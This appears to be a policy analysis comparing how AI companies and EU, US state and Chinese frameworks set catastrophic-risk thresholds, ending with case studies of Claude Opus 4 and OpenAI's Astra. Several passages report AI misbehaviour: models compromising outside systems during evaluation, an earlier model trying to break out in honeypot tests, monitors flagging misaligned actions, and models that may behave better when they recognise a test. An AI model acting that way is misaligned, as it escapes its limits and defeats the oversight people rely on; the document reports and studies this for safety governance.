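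But this works only if the criminal can switch from one model to another. The danger from a misaligned system inside a company is different. If Anthropic's AI sabotages safety research at Anthropic, the harm is no smaller because a competitor's AI is doing the same at the competitor. Google's rules reflect this difference, since they list other public models among the considerations for misuse but not for deployment risk from automated research or misalignment. Anthropic's provisions on marginal risk, by contrast, apply to every kind of catastrophic risk.

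It's also uncertain whether competitors would carry on at full speed during a pause or slow down once the pressure from a leading company eased. Anthropic's case is strongest when several competitors are equally advanced and at least one is careless. It is much weaker when Anthropic is ahead, because the company then sets much of the pace.

One could object that Anthropic has changed what its policy protects. Anthropic used to promise that its own models wouldn't expose people to an unacceptable risk, and it now aims to lower the total risk from everyone's models. A company with that aim may knowingly create a danger if it believes the alternative is worse. People exposed to Anthropic's models could reasonably feel that they had lost a protection, even if the change made them safer on average.

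Anthropic could reply that the harm to be prevented was always a catastrophe, whoever caused it, and that its own models were just the source of risk it could control. Keeping the old promise would defeat its purpose if it made a catastrophe more likely. On this view, the harm is the same, but the company's duty to prevent it has changed.

That change makes the duty harder to check. To test the old promise, an auditor needed to know about Anthropic's models and safeguards, but testing the new aim also requires working out what competitors would have done if Anthropic had stopped. Nobody can observe that, and every leading developer can argue that its own presence makes things better.

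Letting a company justify going ahead without safeguards by pointing to its competitors also gives it less reason to hurry to develop them. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped METR develop the original idea, explains that responsible scaling policies were supposed to make developers work urgently on safeguards by barring them from training a more capable model until the safeguards were ready.

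GovAI worries that other companies will use version 3 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but on balance it still prefers a company that is honest about its constraints to one that makes promises it won't keep. That seems right, because a promise that everyone expects a company to break gives false comfort. But Anthropic could have been equally honest while stating a level of risk so high that it would stop regardless of what its competitors did.

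### Five acceptable risks

If every company considers only the risk it adds, the total can exceed what the public would tolerate. Suppose five developers each release a model that could help terrorists make a known biological weapon. The models have different weaknesses and attract different attackers, so each adds an independent 0.4 percent chance per year of a mass-casualty attack. Each developer accepts up to 0.5 percent, so all five models pass, but the public would tolerate no more than 1 percent from all AI models together.

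The chance of at least one attack in a year is:

> 1 − (1 − 0.004)⁵ ≈ 0.0198

The combined risk from the five developers is about 2 percent a year, twice what the public would tolerate. Over ten years it is about 18 percent, compared with 4 percent if only one developer had released a model. Every developer kept to its own limit, but nobody had set those limits to keep the total within the public's 1 percent. A limit of 0.2 percent each would have done so, though a sixth developer with the same limit would push the total above 1 percent.

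Total risk can be unacceptable even when no single developer adds to it. Suppose five developers each offer a model without strong protections, attackers need only one of these models, and the chance of an attack is 2 percent a year as long as any of the five lacks strong protections. If one developer withdraws its model, attackers will use one of the other four, and the chance will stay at 2 percent. Each developer can therefore correctly claim that its marginal risk is zero. The risk falls only if all five strengthen their protections.

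This second case is the one Anthropic fears, and a developer that stopped alone would achieve nothing directly. Marginal risk is the right measure of what one company's release would change, but it can't show whether people are safe enough. If every company relies on it, no company has to answer for the total risk.

Anthropic partly deals with this in its February report by defining absolute risk as the risk the whole industry would pose if all developers had models and practices like Anthropic's. Under this definition, each of the five in the second case would have to report 2 percent instead of zero. The policy also requires the company to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if it thinks its marginal contribution is small. The public would then know about the danger, but no one would be obliged to reduce it.

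### Conditions meant to limit abuse

OpenAI and Google also make allowances for what competitors have released. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The three companies set different conditions for using this kind of argument.

| Company | When competitors count | What the company has to do |
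|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it won't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer |
| Google | Another public model has similar capabilities and weaker safeguards | Weigh this with the other evidence about remaining risk |
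| Anthropic | It judges the industry's absolute risk to be high and relies partly on marginal risk to continue | Publish its comparison with competitors, the benefits of continuing and its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation; get approval from its board and trust if the argument plays a major role |

OpenAI's conditions are the strictest about the resulting risk. The requirement to stay more protective than a competitor isn't much of a constraint by itself if the competitor is careless. If the competitor's filter blocked half of all dangerous requests and OpenAI's blocked 99 percent, OpenAI could let its own fall to 60 percent and still meet that condition. The requirement not to meaningfully raise the overall risk would prevent this. But OpenAI doesn't define "meaningfully", and five developers could each make a change too small to count, even if the changes together raised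 the risk meaningfully.

Google's framework requires the least. Google doesn't have to announce that a competitor's weak safeguards contributed to a decision, so outsiders might never know. It also uses different baselines for setting thresholds and accepting risk. For misuse thresholds, it measures a model's help against a world without generative AI. When it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it can compare the model with others already on the market. A model could therefore reach the threshold and still be released with little change to its safeguards, because similar models are already available. OpenAI's framework has a similar mismatch, since it measures new capabilities against a 2021 baseline but its competitor clause depends on present conditions.

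Readers would learn the most from Anthropic's conditions, because they would see how the company thought it compared with its competitors and how much this affected its decision. Requiring approval from the board and the trust also adds some independence, since the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve an ordinary report on their own. However, the conditions apply only if Anthropic itself judges the industry's risk to be high, so a company that rated the same risk "low" could continue without meeting any of them.

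Anthropic also made three commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them could require a delay, and both concern models that cross its threshold for automated research. Under the first, if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will drop this requirement if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Under the second, if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their efforts to reduce risk, and delay until it can do so. The third commitment is to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard when the cost is comparable, though not necessarily to delay.

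These commitments follow from the collective-action argument, since they apply when little would be lost by pausing or when everyone else is being careful. But they don't cover the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and the evidence about their safeguards is mixed. If four competitors had excellent protections and a fifth didn't, Anthropic would not be committed to waiting until its own were as good as the other four's. It says only that it would strongly consider pausing in such cases.

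By August 2026, competitors were showing some restraint. Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because the company couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. An analyst told Axios it would be notable if everyone slowed down except one of the leading companies, meaning Anthropic. Anthropic then had no plans to release its strongest model, but it hadn't committed to pausing its internal work.

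In November, Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. It also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The delay shows that a leading developer can sometimes stop for safety without waiting for everyone else. It doesn't refute the collective-action argument, because six weeks is far shorter than the kind of pause that might make a company lose its influence. Anthropic's policy leaves open how long a developer could stop before that happened, and much of the case for putting marginal risk first depends on the answer.

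## What government frameworks ask for

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws about the most serious risks from advanced AI models. Each law defines the harm it covers, in some cases more clearly than developers do. But none sets a capability threshold or limits how much risk may remain when a developer releases a model, so developers still decide both.

### Systemic risk in the European Union

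The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest rules on general-purpose models for those with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 3* defines this as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread widely through the businesses that build on a model.

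The examples in one of the Act's explanatory notes, the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 110*, include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, and the spread of illegal or false content. They would easily cover a stolen election, which OpenAI's definition of severe harm leaves out. The examples show what the EU wants to protect, but Article 3 doesn't define "significant" or give a death toll or sum of money, so readers can't tell how much damage would count.

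According to the Act's opening article, in AGORA's copy, the law is meant to improve the EU's internal market and promote trustworthy AI "while ensuring a high level of protection" of health, safety and fundamental rights. No one could test a model against a "high level" of protection.

The definition of systemic risk also depends on how advanced other models are. Suppose the best models of 2027 can guide a novice to a pandemic pathogen, and by 2030 much better models exist. The 2027 models are still just as useful to a terrorist. On a literal reading, though, their capabilities no longer match those of the most advanced models, so the risk they pose may no longer count as systemic. This makes sense if the aim is to catch new dangers as they appear, but it's a strange way to describe a harm.

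### Acceptable risk under the Code of Practice

The Act requires developers of these models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Act is vague about what this means in practice. A voluntary Code of Practice supplies the detail. Regulators presume that a company following the Code is complying with the Act, which gives companies a strong reason to sign. When the Code came out in July 2025, OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic supported it and Meta refused to sign.

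Independent experts led the drafting of the part on severe risks, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Every signatory has to assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure
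- harmful manipulation of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers

The Code treats human control as worth protecting even if losing it causes no deaths. It includes manipulation among the systemic risks because manipulation could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code's list of topics to consider includes concentration of power, the environment and animal welfare.

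For each risk, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, then estimates its probability and severity. The estimate can be a range of percentages or a word such as "moderate".

The developer then has to explain how it will decide whether the risk is acceptable. For the four listed risks, it must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one the model hasn't reached, and describe the safeguards it would need at each tier. It has to leave a safety margin, in case tests have missed some of the model's abilities or attackers get around the safeguards. Finally, it has to explain why these measures keep each risk, and the model's overall risk, acceptable. If the risk isn't acceptable, the developer can't proceed until it is, and may have to withdraw a model already on the market.

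This is an outcome standard, and it addresses all four questions a reader might ask about a threshold, but providers write most of the answers. CSET confirms that they "get to determine the level of risk they deem acceptable themselves". It sees some protection in requiring providers to define the criteria in advance, since they can't then quietly relax them just before a release.

The reasoning is also circular. The developer must show that its criteria keep the risk acceptable, but the Code's glossary doesn't define "acceptable" and describes the criteria only as those the developer uses to decide whether the risk is acceptable. A company comfortable with a 5 percent annual chance of a mass-casualty attack could set its tiers to allow that risk, then truthfully report that they kept the risk acceptable.

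The European AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, would have grounds to object. Signatories agree to interpret every commitment "in light of the objective to assess and mitigate systemic risks". Their tiers must be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for that purpose. They must also consider other software that people may combine with the model. If a model could guide a novice to a pathogen only with the help of another company's biology program, the developer couldn't dismiss the danger just because the model alone fell short of a tier. No company framework contains such a clear instruction to interpret its rules by their purpose.

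The Code goes further on security and sets a minimum. Developers choose which attackers their defences must withstand, but they have to include insiders and outside groups equivalent to about ten experienced professionals who have major attack infrastructure in place and spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. A developer must aim to stop such a group unless its model is less capable than one that anybody can already download. The Code sets this minimum by describing the attackers, without estimating a probability.

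### What the Commission can do about it

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models itself, restrict access to the market and fine companies up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office can also require a developer to withdraw a model, according to the Chinese report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

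So far the Office has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, had complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

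Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that access to the companies won't be enough, because the Office is enforcing definitions that it has little power over and can't easily compare. Each developer decides for itself what "safe" means, which test result is conclusive and when to stop testing, and nobody requires it to disclose these as decisions. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found the same problem with biological risk. Companies measure it with different methods and baselines and report it in different formats, so an official can't readily tell whose model is more dangerous.

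In Europe, signatories give their full frameworks to the Office, whose officials can overrule a developer. Signatories have to publish only summaries, and only when this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars in California

California's law SB 53 requires developers to publish their frameworks but doesn't assign any official to decide whether the frameworks are good enough.

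The harm is much more exact than in Europe. By the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of three things in that incident:

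- provide expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

These conditions exclude more harms than the numerical thresholds do. Suppose a criminal gang directs a model at every step to shut down hospital computers, and 60 patients die. The death toll is high enough, but the attack doesn't meet the second condition because the gang was supervising the model. OpenAI and Google both have thresholds for models that help human hackers, and the EU lists the same danger. Ten separate attacks that each killed 40 people wouldn't count either, despite the total of 400 deaths. The definition doesn't include election manipulation.

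The law also excludes the risk from information that is already public in much the same form, unless the public source is another AI model. A developer therefore can't excuse dangerous answers by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives them too. On this point California is stricter than the companies, whose frameworks let them take competitors into account.

A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects. One is "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Others include applying safeguards after those assessments, and reviewing whether the safeguards are adequate before the company releases a model or uses it extensively itself.

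California's law ties thresholds to a defined harm, which some companies had not done. This is partly why OpenAI has a separate compliance document. But the law doesn't specify where a threshold should be, what safeguards must achieve or how much risk may remain. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill calls it a "very light-touch approach" that only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

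The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to publish a required document or report an incident, makes a materially false statement about its risks, or breaks its own framework. That maximum is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company the full law covers, which would take in just over $500 million a year. A company that finds its framework too demanding may change it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

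### What New York and Illinois add

New York's RAISE Act was originally more ambitious. The version lawmakers passed in June 2025 required a developer's safety protocol to specify protections that would reduce the risk of "critical harm", according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). After negotiations with the governor, the final law instead requires a published framework describing how the developer handles catastrophic risk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that New York and California now define catastrophic risk the same way and require identical frameworks.

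The laws still differ in other ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident in New York and 15 days in California. New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee its law, and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes that this office can adopt rules to implement the law. The office might use this power to require clearer thresholds, but nobody knows yet whether it will, because the law takes effect only in January 2027.

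Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an outside party to audit their compliance each year from January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) calls this a significant duty with no equivalent in the other two states, and puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the duty to have a framework also starts in 2028, while whistleblower protections begin a year earlier.

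Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification. An auditor can discover that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, which a reader of the published framework can't. But a compliance audit doesn't establish whether the test was the right one, or whether the company should have released the model after seeing the result.

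### What China names as protected

China has a similarly named national document, the AI Safety Governance Framework. Chinese cybersecurity bodies, guided by the country's internet regulator, published version 2.0 in September 2025. It is guidance for developers, users and officials, with no penalties of its own.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework sets out to protect national security, the public interest, and the lawful rights and interests of individuals and organisations. Chinese law defines national security broadly enough to include the political system, so this list covers both preventing a pandemic and protecting the government. The second version gives more attention to extreme dangers than the first. It adds a principle about preventing loss of control and warns that AI could spread the knowledge needed for nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons.

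The framework suggests grading risks by where people use an AI system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. Officials can use these grades to decide which systems need more attention, but the framework doesn't set a threshold at which a developer must stop.

### Why computing power and revenue are not harms

The numerical thresholds in the European and American laws determine which models and developers the rules apply to; they are not safety limits. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ basic arithmetic operations. California requires a developer to publish a framework only if it exceeds 10²⁶ operations and has annual revenue above $500 million.

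These figures only determine who has to follow the rules. A law might require inspections for every dam over fifteen metres high, but inspectors would still need to know which town was in danger and how safe it had to be.

California's law shows why legislators prefer such figures. Each year, a state department must review whether they still fit, favouring definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that a company can apply before it starts training. Computing power and revenue do well on all three criteria. A definition based on danger would be hard to apply before training, because nobody knows how dangerous a model is before it exists.

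But a model can fall below a computing-power threshold and still be just as dangerous, because better methods reduce the computing power needed to train it. If those methods made each unit of computing power three times as productive every year, a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train in the first year would take about 7 × 10²⁵ in the second, which is below California's threshold, and about 7 × 10²⁴ in the fourth, which is below the EU's as well.

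The EU's threshold is also likely to cover too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's Code expected it to apply to between five and fifteen companies. They warned that hundreds of models might pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years, most of them nowhere near the frontier, and urged the Commission to raise the figure or consider thresholds based on capability. An explanatory note in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act says that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and the associated systemic risk, so the EU can judge its own figure against that purpose. California, by contrast, simply defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model that passes 10²⁶ operations.

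Revenue is even less directly related to harm. If two companies train equally capable models, and one earns $600 million a year while the other earns $400 million, only the first has to publish a framework, though both have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about their models. The two models would be equally useful to a terrorist. The threshold spares smaller companies the cost of compliance, and legislators raised it from $100 million to $500 million in response to the bill's opponents. They acknowledged in the law that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks, and that the state might then need more legislation.

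### The texts compared

| Text | Harm | How capability leads to harm | What safeguards must achieve | Who decides how much risk may remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Significant harm to health, safety, security, rights or society, with no figures | The developer writes scenarios for four listed risks and any others it finds | Acceptable risk, with a safety margin | The developer, though the Commission can intervene |
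| California, SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Three kinds of model behaviour | Whatever the developer's framework promises | The developer |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California | The developer, though a state office can adopt rules |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Catastrophic risk, in a law largely in line with California's | The developer assesses it in its framework | Whatever the framework promises, with annual compliance audits from 2028 | The developer |
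| China, AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Harm to national security, the public interest or people's lawful rights | A list of risks from the technology, its uses and their wider effects | Recommended measures only | No stated limit |

### Whether the laws enforce their own purpose

The American state laws state a purpose in their definitions, but they largely enforce disclosure and each developer's compliance with its own framework.

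Suppose a company in California promises not to release a model that would give a novice more than a 1 percent chance of making a biological weapon, then estimates the chance at 1.5 percent and releases the model anyway. A second California company promises to keep risks at "an appropriate level", estimates the chance at 10 percent, and releases its model too. The Attorney General has a strong case against the first company and a weak one against the second, even though the second company's model is more dangerous. The same definition of catastrophic risk applies to both companies, but it doesn't forbid either of them from creating such a risk.

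As the California and New York bills moved toward becoming law, they came to cover smaller disasters while requiring less to prevent them. In July 2025, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 53 defined a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, and it required independent audits from 2030. By September, legislators had lowered the number to 50, dropped the audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York's number had also been 100, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), and it too fell to 50 as the duty to specify protections was removed. Neither final law requires companies to keep the risk below that number, so lowering it demanded little of them.

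California's definition has some legal force. Employees who work on serious safety incidents can report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, and the law protects them from retaliation even if their employer has fully followed its framework. Companies must regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith, and a promise of "appropriate" safety is almost too vague to be false. The definition therefore affects what companies must disclose and when employees are protected for reporting, but it doesn't determine which models a company can release.

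The EU AI Act requires developers to mitigate systemic risks, so a company that fully followed a weak framework could still face an order from the Commission. An official could argue that the level of risk the company accepts defeats the purpose of the rules, but would have no agreed figure to cite, while the company would have a detailed document justifying its own. Until the Commission wins such an argument, developers will probably assume they can set the acceptable level of risk themselves.

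### Why legislators chose disclosure

California's legislators wrote in the law that major developers had already begun publishing frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public. They therefore wanted "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" so that the state would learn about risks in time, without burdening smaller companies. They also wrote that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", but they didn't make that a duty.

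Politics also shaped SB 53. A more ambitious bill, SB 1047, would have created a state board to issue regulations and set auditing standards. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and convened a group of experts, whose recommendations SB 53 was meant to implement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* explains the new approach by saying that governments can't track these risks unless developers disclose what their systems can do and how they manage the dangers.

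The Assembly's analysis adds a more general argument, taken from an international report on AI safety. A government that acts before it has good evidence may make useless or unnecessary rules, but if it waits, a sudden jump in capability may leave people unprotected. Disclosure is a reasonable response to this dilemma because it produces evidence without committing the state to a rule that may be wrong. The European Code similarly calls the best methods for ensuring safety "an evolving challenge", and it credits companies that achieve the same safety by other means.

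These are good reasons not to write detailed technical rules, but weaker reasons to let developers set the level of safety. A government that doesn't know which filter works best can still insist that novices must not be able to make a pathogen.

CSET argues for a public standard because a company with no defined limit can choose one at release, when it has a commercial reason to be less careful. A common limit would also keep a careful company from falling behind careless ones, which Anthropic worried about when it weakened its own promise.

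Martino Lena proposes a milder remedy, a public taxonomy that would make developers' choices visible without telling them what to choose. This would help officials compare companies, but someone would still have to decide which risks were tolerable. A company that openly accepted a one-in-a-hundred risk would meet the requirement just as fully as a company that accepted a one-in-a-million risk.

Risk estimates are still too uncertain for a court to fine a company for exceeding a numerical limit. An easier place to start may be the approach in the EU's security rule, which requires every developer to be able to stop an attacker with a specified amount of skill, time and money. Testers can imitate such an attacker, and legislators could describe a would-be bioterrorist in the same way.

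Legislators who want to learn first and set a standard later would also need a plan for setting it, and California doesn't have one. The department that reviews the state's law each year has to recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but the law doesn't require anyone to recommend how safe the models should be.

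## What happened when thresholds were reached

In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the biological threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra because it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Unlike Anthropic, which already had a written standard to apply, OpenAI had to work out what a Critical model needed while it was building one.

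### Claude Opus 4 and the biological threshold

When Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4, it was no longer able to rule out that the model could significantly help people with modest resources make biological weapons, but it hadn't shown that the model could.

In February 2026 Anthropic described how it had reached this position. Its models had come to pass most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly and easily. These results undermined the argument that the risk was low but did not show that it was high. Anthropic then supported an extensive trial in a real laboratory to get better evidence, but those results were also ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

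Anthropic treated its doubt as a reason to add protections, and the expected harm is the easiest way to justify that choice. Suppose the staff think there is a 20 percent chance that a model has passed the threshold. Their best guess would be that it has not. But suppose also that an unprotected model past the threshold would add a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a pandemic that kills seven million people. That is 700 expected deaths a year if the model has passed the threshold, or 140 given the 20 percent chance that it has. Protections that cost $10 million a year and prevented most of those deaths would be well worth the money. These numbers are invented, but almost any plausible ones would justify adding a filter without waiting for proof.

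It helped that the filter was affordable, and Anthropic found that it could introduce ASL-3 by itself at reasonable cost. Nobody knows what the company would have done if the same doubt had meant cancelling a release.

The thresholds were also meant to prompt action beyond Anthropic, and the precaution served this purpose less well. Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, it would protect that model and then use its evidence to persuade other developers and governments to act. Some companies did adopt similar filters for biological weapons. But Anthropic found its thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and admitted that its internal uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action by others. A company can take precautions against a danger that may not exist, but it will struggle to persuade a legislature to require them of its competitors.

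This ambiguity was one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy in February 2026, along with a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of meeting the higher safety levels alone. The company could manage the uncertainty when it could respond with a better filter, but at the higher levels the same uncertainty could have committed it to protections it didn't think it could build.

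### How OpenAI reached a verdict on Astra

OpenAI published its first announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), on 7 August, the morning after staff concluded that they couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, 25 days later, the company confirmed that Astra had reached it.

OpenAI used automated benchmarks and experts to test whether Astra met the Critical threshold, which covers models that can break into many well-defended systems without human help. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. The company worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a private version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra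 did much better than OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found two flaws that nobody had reported and used them in an attack.

In the expert-led tests, Astra built an attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a web page. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control of the machine.

This evidence is far more direct than the evidence on biological weapons. Evaluators can't ask a novice to make and release a pathogen, but they can test whether a model can break into a well-defended computer. Deciding whether the threshold had been reached still required judgment, because it refers to "many" critical systems and OpenAI described attacks on only a few kinds of software. Browsers are also quite different from critical systems such as power grids. But browsers and operating systems are among the most heavily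 defended software, so it was reasonable to expect that Astra could break into other systems too.

### From the warning to the release

OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning.

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Said it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused Astra work that didn't meet new security controls |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models it meant to deploy, with its largest planned run still on hold |
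| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

The threshold wasn't the only reason for the delay. In July, OpenAI models had compromised outside systems during evaluation. This is evidence that requirements that begin at deployment can fail to prevent earlier harm. For a model at the High cyber threshold, the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment only if OpenAI deploys the model internally on a large scale. At the Critical threshold, it requires safeguards throughout development.

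OpenAI has linked the two-week training pause mainly to the July incident. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra was a few weeks late because "everything was paused after Hugging Face" and the company then took extra time over safety. So OpenAI might well have paused training even if its framework had no Critical threshold.

Some of the other steps came directly from the threshold. From 7 August, OpenAI monitored all use of Astra with tools, but for its other advanced models the new rule covered only reinforcement learning and evaluations. It also required its strictest security for Astra, including isolation from the internet designed to hold even if a model broke through one layer. Many Astra projects had to wait until staff moved them to systems that met this standard, starting with safety research.

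Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, justified the slowdown without mentioning a threshold. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". This standard compares what AI can do with how well people can control it, which is closer to the real danger than a score on a hacking test. It is also much easier to reinterpret, since Altman didn't say how to measure either one.

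### Safeguards for two routes to harm

When OpenAI chose Astra's safeguards, it started from two ways the model could cause severe harm. A criminal or hostile state might use it to attack important systems, or the model might take harmful actions that nobody had authorised. The framework already separates malicious users from misaligned models, so in this respect OpenAI followed the method it wrote down in 2025.

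To guard against malicious users, the company trained Astra to refuse more reliably, added classifiers to catch what the model let through, and made the model more cautious with accounts that looked risky. It also withheld the most advanced cyber abilities from ordinary users. It gave them first to a small group of testers and planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue, an OpenAI programme for people who defend computer systems.

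OpenAI accepted that these measures would sometimes block legitimate work, including on defence. In Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin said the same capabilities could help defenders fix serious weaknesses or make attackers more effective. That is a good reason to restrict who can use them rather than remove them.

OpenAI's first safeguard against unauthorised actions was training Astra to respect security restrictions and stay within its task. As a second safeguard, other AI systems monitor Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop it automatically. OpenAI uses a similar arrangement internally, where Astra models must also pass an alignment test before staff can use them.

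Misuse by criminals and break-ins by the model itself need separate safeguards. Identity checks keep criminals away from Astra's strongest abilities, but they don't stop the model from breaking into a system while working for an honest customer. If OpenAI had thought only about criminals, it could have kept Astra inside the company and considered the problem solved.

### What the test results show about severe harm

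Before the release, OpenAI published two comparisons of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of disallowed requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. In "honeypot" tests, which gave a model the chance to break into the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task, Sol tried to break in 56 percent of the time and Astra never did.

The share of dangerous requests that were not refused fell from 41 percent with Sol to 8.5 percent with Astra. But an attacker who made ten independent attempts would still have about a 59 percent chance of getting at least one request through against Astra, compared with more than 99 percent against Sol. In practice the attacker would also have to get past the classifiers and avoid losing the account, so the whole system should be safer than this calculation implies.

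The comparison with Sol may also be a little generous to Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that, for one fixed set of jailbreak tests, the company used attacker models instructed to break earlier GPT models. Sol was therefore likely to do badly on those tests. To check that Astra hadn't just learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that it hadn't used to produce training data. It also ran longer tests in which attackers could adapt to Astra's answers, and counted the defence as successful only if every attempt failed. Astra did better than earlier models on these longer tests too, and they are more useful because a determined criminal would behave in much the same way.

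When OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release, it gave no estimate of the probability of severe harm, and neither refusal rate measures that probability. A fivefold improvement could leave the danger tiny or still far too large, depending on how large it was before.

The honeypot result is good evidence that Astra wouldn't readily repeat the behaviour from the July incident, because OpenAI based the test on that incident and used the hardest tasks from the same evaluation. It is weaker evidence about temptations that OpenAI hasn't thought of. Even within the test, a score of zero doesn't establish that the true rate is zero. If OpenAI had run 300 trials and seen no attempts, the rate could still be as high as about 1 percent. A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave better than it would elsewhere.

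OpenAI added a warning of this kind to the system card on 9 September, six days after the release. The card now says that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", and that readers should also consider the failures that remain and signs that Astra can recognise a test. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors still flagged Astra for serious misaligned behaviour, though only about half as often as Sol.

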